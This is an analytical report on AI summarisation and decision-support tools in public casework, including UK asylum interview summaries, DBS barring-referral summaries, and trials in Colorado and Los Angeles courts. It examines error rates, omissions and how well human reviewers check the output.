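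The evaluation also says the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%. This seems to be a relative increase from the trial, where suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points from a base of 49%. It is not evidence that caseworkers in the pilot gave better advice.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives caseworkers' reasons for using or not using the chatbot during the pilot. Those who used it liked its speed and visible sources, and some used it to double-check the steps and documents a client would need. Others needed it so rarely that they forgot it existed, or wanted information it lacked about local services such as shelters. Some worried that the rules it quoted were out of date and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. Such caution is reasonable where the law changes often, but it would also lead people to reject correct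 answers, as they did in the trial.

Some caseworkers didn't open the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer. If they do know it, this is the right choice, because wrong suggestions did the most damage on familiar questions and right ones helped least. But without the chatbot, caseworkers in the trial got a quarter of the easy questions wrong, and people who are mistaken about a rule have no particular reason to look it up.

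## Summaries in live use: asylum interviews and barring referrals

Since April 2026, caseworkers who decide asylum claims in the UK have been able to use Asylum Case Summarisation, an AI tool that summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, the ministry responsible, tried out the tool in 2024 and has checked some of its output since the launch, so error figures exist for both the trial and everyday use. Claimants who fled without papers may have little other evidence, so a fact missing from the summary may appear only in the transcript.

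### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trial rounds in two offices that happened to be available. In the first round, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Over both rounds, the group with the tool logged 334 cases and the comparison group 95.

Caseworkers with the tool recorded spending an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that this time was spent reading the transcript, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the original. Ministers say that caseworkers still read everything. A summary could save some time even if they do, because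 caseworkers often have to remind themselves what a claim is about, and the Home Office designed the tool partly for that. But the evaluation gives no figure for how much of each transcript caseworkers read, so they could have saved the 23 minutes partly by skipping many pages.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot version simple. Some caseworkers said this meant they saved hardly any time, presumably because they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to confirm.

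Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered the survey after the first round, and the evaluators discarded the second survey because only six people answered it. Most first-round respondents (77%) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The often-quoted 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries corresponds to six of the 26 respondents. Even if those who answered were typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 42%.

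### Why the pilot could not test the human check

Technical specialists read each summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way.

The screening protected claimants, but it also removed the summaries that would have shown whether caseworkers notice errors. The specialists may have missed some faulty summaries, but nobody counted these or recorded whether a caseworker spotted one. The Home Office could have tested whether caseworkers notice errors, without risk to anyone, by attaching faulty summaries to closed cases and asking caseworkers to decide the cases again.

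The pilot's other reassuring results depend on the same screening. In interviews, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence even for good summaries, because people often misjudge such things. The food-stamp caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy, for example, were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time specialists spent reading every summary first.

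Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar share of each. The evaluation concludes that the tool had no effect on quality, but the pilot was too small to rule out a substantial effect. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), found that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. If about half of decisions normally pass review, a difference of up to 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 could be due to chance. The reviewers checked only some of those cases, so even a larger difference could be.

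Tuckett's figures also give a baseline for asylum decisions before the summaries were introduced. In 6% of the sample, reviewers thought the outcome was probably wrong or found a critical error in an area such as safeguarding or modern slavery. In another 40%, they found significant or critical errors but thought the outcome was probably right. These measurements are uncertain, because the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory over the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two sets of figures.

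Some of the problems start in the interview, before a model summarises the transcript. Home Office managers expected most interviews to take two hours, and inspectors found that caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had failed to explore important facts. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would lack those facts. However, 73% of the caseworkers Tuckett surveyed said that in their unit the person who interviews the claimant always or often also makes the decision. Caseworkers who conducted the interview are more likely than others to notice an omission from the summary, provided that they still remember the interview.

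### From the launch to the first checks

In April 2026, an MP asked for the error rates of the Home Office's asylum tools. The minister's reply, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), repeated the pilot figures. The summary tool went live a week later, on April 27. In an answer published the next day, Norris told Parliament that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in use.

Most of what is known about the period since then comes from Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. With help from two MPs, it spent six months collecting ministers' answers, letters and responses to freedom of information requests. Its report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that Home Office specialists had checked only 203 summaries between April and July. According to Illingworth, 139 passed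 and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with no reported result.

Illingworth also quotes the Home Office's definition of a failure. Specialists score each summary on a form with five criteria, and a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. A summary does not fail for a low score on relevance, the criterion that covers whether it left out the most important facts from the interview.

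This matters because omissions are the more common fault in summaries by recent models. Suppose a claimant describes two arrests and the summary accurately reports only the first. The summary could pass, because it contains no false statement and still tells the caseworker roughly what the claim is about. A specialist might decide that a summary missing the central part of the claim is no use for orientation and fail it, but the rule leaves this to the specialist. The reported failure rate therefore probably excludes some summaries with serious omissions.

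### How much the 22% can tell

The 45 failures are 22% of the 203 summaries. If the summaries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would be about 17% to 28%. But Illingworth does not explain how the specialists chose them. The true rate could be much lower if they picked summaries that seemed doubtful, and higher or lower if they took the first ones available from a few offices. The interval does not account for uncertainty about how the summaries were chosen.

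Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review. Of the 56 that specialists reviewed again, 30 failed. The table shows how the failure rate changes depending on what is counted. All the intervals assume a random sample.

| What counts as a failure | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check, of all 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Failed the first check, of the 184 with a reported result | 24% | 19–31% |
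| Failed the second review, of all 203 | 15% | 11–20% |

If the 56 included all 45 initial failures, at most 11 were reviewed again for another reason. Since 26 of the 56 did not fail the second time, at least 15 must have failed only the first review. Specialists using the same form can evidently disagree about what is good enough. The lower figure may be more accurate if the second reviewers were more careful, but knowing that a summary is in dispute may also change how they judge it.

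Open Rights Group compares both rates with the 9% in the pilot and concludes that the tool is doing worse in live use, as EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports. EIN, the Electronic Immigration Network, is a specialist news service. If the Home Office had measured the same thing both times, the gap between 9% and 22% would be too large to put down to chance. But several things changed:

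- In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. The live rule has no such ground for failure, so it could pass some that the pilot would have removed.
- The live check can fail an accurate summary for not being useful, which the published reasons for removal in the pilot do not mention.
- Specialists read every summary in the pilot. In live use, they read a selection.
- The pilot took place in two offices, while the live tool serves all asylum caseworkers and a wider mix of claims.

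The first difference would make the live tool look better than it is by the pilot's standard, and the second would make it look worse. The figures therefore don't show that the tool deteriorated, but they do undermine the 9% as a guide to what caseworkers now receive. Ministers were still using the 9% figure a week before the launch.

### Three summaries in a thousand

Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this relies on an estimate that it handled about 17,500 cases a month, or 70,000 over four months. The true share is probably higher, because the tool launched at the end of April and had been in use for only about three months by the end of July. The 70,000 estimate also exceeds the number of people waiting for a first decision, which according to Tuckett had dropped below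 50,000 the previous November. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, for example, the specialists checked 1% of them.

The share of summaries checked hardly affects the estimate of the error rate, because 203 randomly chosen summaries give almost the same interval whether they come from 20,000 or 70,000. But a small share leaves most of the failed summaries unchecked, which matters for the people they concern. At a failure rate of 22%, 20,000 summaries would include about 4,400 failures, of which the specialists would have found 45. For comparison, the Home Office aims to review 2% of asylum decisions and 2% of interviews.

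Caseworkers therefore have to find nearly all the faulty summaries themselves. They can report them to an inbox, which Illingworth found had received seven reports in four months. Caseworkers may have noticed many more problems, relied on the transcript and not bothered to write in, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many errors they caught. The Home Office can't use the inbox to judge whether the human check works.

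Norris told Parliament that the department's routine quality reviews check whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted with the claim. According to Illingworth, that check does not cover the summary. A reviewer could confirm that the transcript was in the file and that the decision referred to it without learning that a misleading summary had shaped how the caseworker read the transcript.

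### The criticisms and the Home Office's replies

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. Norris replies that they must read all the evidence before they decide. Both statements can be true, since caseworkers can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. They also have little time for either. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. About 42% of caseworkers were leaving each year, typically after 11 months in the job, so many of those checking summaries have little experience.

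Another complaint is that nobody tells claimants about the tool. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed this in August 2026. Claimants can correct the interview record but don't see the summary, although they are the people most likely to notice what it leaves out. The Home Office says the tool only assists caseworkers and can't decide a claim, but a summary can still affect the caseworker's decision.

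Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion by three barristers on the tools. According to EIN, they concluded that aspects of the Home Office's practice are probably unlawful, especially the failure to inform applicants. The opinion gives lawyers grounds for challenging decisions, but a campaigning organisation commissioned it, and it has no legal force until a court agrees.

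The Home Office has also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it asks for every reason the claimant gave for fearing return, limits the summary's length or asks the model to point out inconsistencies. Each choice would produce a different kind of omission. In June 2026, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold other information, about the pilot's evaluation, because it concerned the formulation of policy and people had supplied some of it in confidence. The ruling settles only what the department must release by law and doesn't make the published results any easier to check.

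No independent body has audited the tools, and the Home Office says it is too soon for an audit because they are "still in early deployment and iteration". That answer is less convincing than it would be during a pilot, because every asylum caseworker in the country can use the tools and the department's own evaluation recommended a full evaluation after deployment. Tuckett's inspection report has one paragraph on AI, and his team gathered its evidence in 2025, before the summary tool launched.

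The department gives a similar reason for other omissions. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms, where the courts and prosecution services have listed their own summarising tools. The Home Office says development started before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. When asked, it said it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, a guide to using AI safely, and referred to the pilots. The pilots ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025 but, as Alsherif and Deen point out, both tools launched nationally afterwards.

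Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It found that the average number of first decisions each month had fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, while the time from interview to decision had risen by 29%, EIN reports. Any time the tools saved has not led to more decisions. But staff numbers, the mix of cases and the size of the queue also affect output, so the figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down.

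### The policy search tool

The other asylum tool, Asylum Policy Search, is a chatbot that answers questions about conditions in claimants' home countries by searching and summarising the Home Office's country policy notes and responses to earlier information requests. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 caseworkers with the tool logged 270 cases and 30 without it logged 214. Those with the tool reported saving 37 minutes per case. They said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident that its answers accurately represented the notes. These are users' impressions, and the evaluation gives no measured error rate.

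Because this tool gives references, its statements are easier to check than those in the interview summaries. But Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) criticises it for producing "summaries of summaries", since the policy notes it draws on already condense longer reports and can be out of date. An error about a country could also affect the claims of many people from there, whereas a faulty interview summary affects one claim.

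The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers access to the tool by July 2025. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied" and that many staff did not know about it. In his survey that month, 38% of caseworkers said they had used it, and 15% said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Some caseworkers were in both groups. Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with this. An agency that monitors only its approved tools will miss errors from other tools.

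In April 2026, Norris said that specialists were still testing the policy tool. By August, Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to EIN.

### Summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the UK's lists of people barred from certain work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others send it referrals, reports that someone may have harmed a person or put them at risk. Since 2026, the caseworkers who first review these cases have received an AI summary of the evidence. In October, the agency published a record of the tool on the government's algorithm register. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length.

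The tool works on evidence documents that arrive through the agency's online portal. It uses one model to caption images, another to help find relevant passages, and a third, OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B, to write the text. It produces a PDF that cites a source document for each point, and attaches it when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, or around 75 each. The agency says caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

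Before the launch, developers tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and finally on about 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure for any of these tests. Even if a tool makes no serious mistakes in 140 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be about 2%. At 1,200 cases a month, that would mean around 25 faulty summaries.

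The agency lists several safeguards. One automated check tests whether each statement follows logically from the evidence, and another tests whether the text stays within the passages that the search retrieved. Caseworkers must verify the output, and the agency samples it for quality. The record lists over-reliance as a risk, which the agency tries to reduce through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material and management oversight. The record has no figures on whether these measures work.

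The automated checks help catch fabrications, but they compare the summary only with what the search retrieved. Suppose page 40 of a referral about a teaching assistant describes an earlier complaint at another school. If the search misses that page, the summary can still match every passage the model received, pass both checks and cite its sources correctly. A caseworker who follows every citation will not reach the missing page. A summary could also pass both checks with correct citations if the captioning model misdescribes a photograph of an injury.

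The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how likely they are to come to light. If the agency intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can challenge a false statement. If an omission leads a caseworker to close a case at the first stage, the person referred has no reason to object, and the people at risk may never hear of it. An agency using this tool would learn most by rereading the full files of a random sample of closed cases.

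The barring tool has two clear advantages over the asylum summaries. Its statements include citations, and the public can read an official description of how it works. The public cannot tell how often caseworkers correct a faulty summary in either case.

### Running on an older model

Open Rights Group says both asylum tools run on GPT-4o, though no published government document names the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it was almost two years old when the Home Office launched the summary tool nationally. GPT-5.4 was already available by then. By late 2026, GPT-4o was several generations behind.

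The 22% failure rate is poor evidence of how well the best current models would summarise an asylum interview. GPT-4o belongs to a generation of models that often wrote a summary even when the documents contained nothing on the topic. In the medical-claims test, the most accurate current model hardly ever contradicted the records. That test differs too much from summarising asylum interviews to predict how far an upgrade would reduce the Home Office's failures, but false statements would probably become much rarer.

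Eighteen months passed between the end of the summary pilot and the launch, which was long enough to repeat an eight-week pilot with a newer model. Some delay in adopting newer models is justified, because a public body has to test a model before using it on people's claims, and each replacement makes the earlier results less relevant. A newer version can also introduce errors that the old one didn't make.

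Several of the faults also have nothing to do with the model's age. Even with GPT-4o, the Home Office could have added references to the transcript, told claimants about the tool, published its instructions and counted a serious omission as a failure. Unless it makes that last change, an upgrade may look better than it is, because even the best current models still often leave out something important.

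## Two controlled trials on real case files

Two Stanford-led teams had people work on the same real historical case files with and without an AI tool, and had someone other than the users score the results. Records of live use can't provide this comparison because they don't show how well caseworkers would have done without the tool. Experienced adjudicators in Colorado liked a tool that drafted questions for them, but on average it didn't make them faster or better. Law students who used a tool to check California debt cases were both faster and more accurate.

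### Drafting questions in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues chose to help adjudicators with fact-finding questions after watching them work. Many adjudicators kept their own questions in spreadsheets and would search for a suitable one, paste it into the case system and rewrite it to fit the claim.

The agency required all claims data to stay on its own systems, so the researchers used a small open-weight model that could run there, Llama 3 8B. They had plenty of past claims and the questions adjudicators had sent, but no instructions of the kind an adjudicator would type into the tool. They therefore had larger models read a claim and its questions and write an instruction that could have produced those questions, such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11". The researchers then trained the small model on 46,000 of these examples to turn a claim and an instruction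 into questions. They used only claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. They also trained a second copy to suggest topics.

Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched conditions every week. The agency promoted one adjudicator midway, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

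Six members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and judged which would be better to send. Their 1,598 comparisons also covered the questions the agency had originally sent and drafts the model had written alone.

Adjudicators with the tool finished a draft only four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). With so few adjudicators, the tool could still save or add about half a minute per draft. It sped up some claims that were quick anyway, but on complex claims adjudicators used the time they saved to edit. Questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool (p = 0.37).

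The model looks much better when compared with the historical questions in the agency's records. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the historical questions 31% of the time. Magesh and colleagues say the model significantly outperformed the historical questions, but with only 90 comparisons the p-value was 0.1, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Adjudicators who worked without the tool also did better than the historical questions, by 56% to 26%.

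So adjudicators working without the model in the trial improved on past practice at least as much as the model did by itself. Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons. The agency may have picked unusually good adjudicators, the trial had no backlog and put all the relevant information on one screen, and people may take more care when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). An agency that compared the model only with its old records would have credited the model with an improvement that staff could make on their own.

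Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions. But in their own direct comparison, reviewers preferred what adjudicators wrote alone to what the model wrote alone. The model might still help an agency that has to take on many new staff in a crisis, but the trial didn't test this.

Adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts without changes and almost completely rewrote 1%. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals, so the editing improved the drafts. The researchers found no evidence that adjudicators relied too much or too little on the drafts. But they didn't plant errors or count missing topics, so the amount of editing can't show how many faults adjudicators missed.

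The tool may have helped some adjudicators more than others. Two said that it often suggested topics they might have missed. These two asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. If other studies find the same, the tool could make a claimant's result depend less on who handles the claim. But the finding is about two people, and the researchers grouped the adjudicators by their answers to a survey about the tool, not by experience.

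### What user satisfaction can tell an agency

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its questions very good or excellent. Agencies often evaluate AI systems with surveys like this, and an agency relying on this survey alone would have had a strong case for adopting the tool.

The more specific questions were more informative. Only half of the adjudicators thought the tool saved time, and all eight said they had to edit its drafts, which fits the measured result. Answers to a general question about usefulness may also reflect whether the work felt less tedious, which is a real benefit but doesn't give claimants faster or better decisions.

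People are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Today's coding tools are far better, but the trial is still evidence about how well people judge their own speed. In a study of 252 physicians whose software drafted their notes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely to be spending less time than the physicians who perceived no reduction.

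*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes another medical group, where most physicians surveyed reported saving hours each week with such software. The system's logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day in writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two groups differed slightly, because everyone could answer the survey but the log analysis included only frequent users. Frequent users had the most to gain, so the gap between reported and logged savings was probably larger than these figures suggest.

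Satisfaction isn't closely related even to the time people think they save. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that 86% of the engineers surveyed were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34. Satisfaction is better suited to predicting whether staff will use a tool at all, which also matters.

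Favourable impressions can also spread beyond the users. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the project, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial found no significant saving in drafting time, and it didn't measure how long claims took to decide. The project also won a national award in 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the judges singled it out for its commitment to evidence and evaluation. It deserves credit for that, but an official in another state could easily take the award as proof that the tool works.

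### An audit of debt judgments in Los Angeles

The California study is about the Default Assistant, the tool that checks whether companies that buy unpaid debts have met seven legal requirements. The fullest account is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a July revision of the paper that first described the tool. It names the court as the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases there, so usually nobody but the court will notice a defect. Staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and have about four minutes for each.

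To see how many defects get through, the researchers audited cases where the court had already granted judgment. Three law students independently checked each case, spending about 14 minutes on it, and their majority view on each requirement became the answer key. The May version of the paper covered 100 cases and the July version covered 188.

| What the defect should have led to | 100 cases (May) | 188 cases (July) |
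|---|---|---|
| No judgment at all | 4% | 4% |
| A smaller judgment | 4% | 10% |
| An amended filing before judgment | 37% | 32% |

Some defects should have prevented judgment, such as a debt past the four-year time limit or a missing record of a sale of the debt. The judgment should have been smaller if the company asked for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. Most defects were technical ones that the company could probably have fixed, such as an address that the evidence didn't support.

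The researchers estimate that the court may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year. If 4% of 30,000 requests should have failed completely, those alone would account for 1,200. But the 4% is based on only about eight of the 188 cases audited, so the true rate could be between 2% and 8%, and the audit covered only companies that buy debts.

### Quotes first, then the answer

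The Default Assistant supports each recommendation with citations. It chooses the passages before it writes the explanation, a method that Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, developed for summaries and answers to questions. Once retrieval has selected the pages for a requirement, the tool works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 copies out the quotes and tables needed to judge the requirement.
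2. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original file. It allows for small differences in wording and spacing, and finds tables by the values in them.
3. If the software finds the passage, it replaces the model's copy with the exact text from the file. If not, it discards the passage.
4. GPT-4.1 receives only the passages that the software found. It answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes an explanation that cites them by number.
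5. The reviewer sees each quote below the explanation and can open the original page, where the passage is usually highlighted.

For example, the tool might report that the company says the last payment was on December 4, 2022. Below this, the reviewer sees the sentence that gives the date, from page 2 of the complaint.

The search in step 2 is the main safeguard. A model that writes an answer and its citations together can invent a quote, but here the search stops any invented quote from reaching the final step. The model can still misread a genuine quote in step 4. It can also leave out an important passage in step 1, and correct citations won't reveal the omission, as with the summaries of barring referrals.

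Short citations are also quicker to check. Slobodkin and colleagues had a model answer questions from several documents. The text cited for each sentence averaged 65 tokens with their basic method and 2,153 with an older method that cited whole sources. They report that the shorter citations cut fact-checking effort by more than half. On an automatic test of whether the cited text supported the answer, their method scored 78.7% and the older one 49.8%. For summaries, their method scored lower, at 79.5% against 88.7%, perhaps because a short passage is more likely to leave out part of the support.

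Citations help only if people use them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references and clicked on at most about 12% for any chatbot, yet their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. A court reviewer has more reason to check references. But in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), showing sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it when it was wrong.

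### Sixty-six law students

Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training session designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The researchers then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the Default Assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and both groups worked through the same list of requirements. The July version compares 204 reviews from each group. "Defects" in the table counts a defective requirement each time it came up in a review, so the same defect can count more than once if several students reviewed the case.

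| Requirement | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, tool alone | Accuracy, aided | Defects | Recall, unaided | Recall, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance when written off | 86% | 94% | 95% | 14 | 79% | 86% |
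| Record of every sale of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 0 | – | – |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0 | – | – |

Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 25.9%. In the May version, with 217 reviews per group, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and the time saving was the same. For seven requirements, this is equivalent to cutting review time from about 5.8 minutes per case to 4.3, close to the four minutes court staff have.

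Recall for the debtor's address fell by one defect, from 13 of 19 among unaided students to 12 among aided students. Recall for the balance also fell by one in the May version, from 14 of 17 to 13, but rose by one in July, from 11 of 14 to 12. Differences this small are almost no evidence of whether the tool helps or harms. The improvement in checking the request against the complaint, from 11 of 18 defects to 17, is more convincing. Worledge and colleagues' own figures put that difference at six, although they say this change, too, comes down to one or two cases.

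Accuracy is a misleading measure here because defects were rare. There were 89 among 1,428 judgements (204 reviews of seven requirements), so someone who marked every requirement "Satisfied" would be right 93.8% of the time. The aided students were right about 93.7% of the time, and the unaided students 88.4%. But someone who marked everything "Satisfied" would find none of the defects, while the unaided students found 67 and the aided students 75.

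The precision and recall figures show that the tool mostly prevented false alarms, in which a student rejected a requirement that the company had met. Aided students made about 75 fewer mistakes in total but missed only eight fewer defects. When a student flagged a defect, it was real about half the time with the tool and a third of the time without it. Fewer false alarms save companies from refiling valid cases, but the audit found that the court has the opposite problem of approving cases it should have stopped. Of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent judgment, aided students caught nine and unaided students eight.

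The time limit affected these figures too. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. This was usually the right answer, so it may have raised slower students' accuracy while lowering their recall. The answer key also has some errors. For instance, the law students who prepared it agreed on the last payment date only 88% of the time before the majority vote.

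Students followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, aided students scored slightly higher than the tool alone. In the food-stamp trial, by contrast, caseworkers with suggestions did worse than the chatbot alone, though the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

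The researchers also tested the tool by itself for bias. They replaced defendants' names in 155 cases with names that people associate with different races and genders. The tool's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They didn't vary addresses or spending patterns, which could also reveal a person's background.

### The chance of getting a whole file right

Errors multiply across the seven requirements, as they did across the eight payslips. If mistakes on different requirements were independent, an unaided student's chance of getting all seven right would be

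0.78 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.42

The same calculation gives 59% for the tool alone and 63% for the students who used it. The figures in the May version give 41%, 58% and 60%. So even with the tool, a reviewer would make at least one mistake in more than a third of files.

This is only a rough guide, because mistakes probably cluster, as misses in retrieval do. A careless or hurried student, for example, may get several requirements wrong in the same file. Without assuming anything about how mistakes are related, we can conclude only that unaided students got between 19% and 78% of files completely right, and aided students between 56% and 88%. The lower limits assume that no file contained more than one mistake, and the upper limits are each group's accuracy on the hardest requirement.

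Courts also don't need every judgement to be right. If a debt is past the time limit, the request should fail whether or not the reviewer notices that the address is wrong too. But a false alarm in a valid file can delay the case even if the other six judgements are correct.

### Why the results differ

The two trials differed in so many ways that no single comparison between them can explain the results.

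| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft questions | Judge seven requirements |
| People | 8 adjudicators | 66 law students new to the task |
| Model | Llama 3 8B, with extra training | GPT-4.1 |
| Citations to the file | No | Yes |
| Score | Reviewers' preferences | Answer key |

The best-supported explanation is that the California tool was better than the people it helped and the Colorado tool was not. In California, the tool alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. In Colorado, reviewers preferred adjudicators' own questions to the model's. Adjudicators could improve the model's drafts by editing them, but only to the standard they could already reach on their own. The California tool's advantage could be due to the task, the model or the students' inexperience.

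Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when checking an answer is faster than finding it. The time savings in their trial partly fit this. Students saved 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact. They saved 18% on the record of sales, which takes more reasoning, and 7% on the agreement to the debt, where the evidence is in one place, but neither saving was statistically significant. A drafted question is harder to check, because no passage in the file proves that it is the right one to ask, and editing used up the time that Colorado's adjudicators saved. But neither trial had the same people both search for facts and draft questions.

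Citations may also have contributed, but the trial can't show how much, because every student who saw recommendations also saw citations. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, gives some indirect evidence that citations help. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

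The checklist can't explain why aided students did better than unaided ones, since both groups had it. It could help explain why both did so much better than the court, which had granted judgment in all of these cases. Unaided students found 67 of the 89 defects. But the students also had training and more time than court staff, and the trial can't separate the effects of these advantages from that of the checklist. A court could adopt a checklist without buying AI, so it would make sense to test one on its own first.

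Experience is a plausible explanation, but neither trial tested it directly. Lobentanzer reports that in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with most of the gain among the less experienced. The two Colorado adjudicators who benefited most also had the weakest unaided drafts. If the same holds in court, attorneys who have reviewed hundreds of these cases may gain less than the students did. But the attorneys also work faster and reject far fewer requests, so the tool might help them more by flagging defects they now miss.

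The court's judges and staff helped design the tool, and the researchers are now planning a year-long study there. It should show whether the tool helps experienced reviewers under real time pressure, and whether they keep checking its citations after months of use. Some reviewers would have to see the recommendations without the citations to measure how much the citations contribute.

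## Checks beyond the individual caseworker

Citations don't reveal omissions, and they leave the checking to one caseworker with a few minutes per file. An agency can add checks that don't depend on that caseworker: a second model, software that applies the rules, a closer review of a sample of cases, or the claimant's knowledge of what happened.

### A second model as checker

A second model can act as a judge, comparing each output with the file and flagging problems. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes based on consultation transcripts, a task much like checking the summary of an asylum interview. They prepared an accurate note for each consultation, then made copies with one planted error each, removing a fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in another 202.

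The researchers first tested whether a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the original. Counting a tie as half,

discrimination = share of pairs with the flawed copy lower + ½ × share of ties

so a judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They tried eight simple judges, varying what the judge had to check, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and how many times they asked it. All eight were good at spotting added or altered content, at 0.79 to 0.94, but on omissions they reached only 0.50 to 0.63. A judge that the researchers' own company uses in production had the same weakness, at 0.89 and 0.52.

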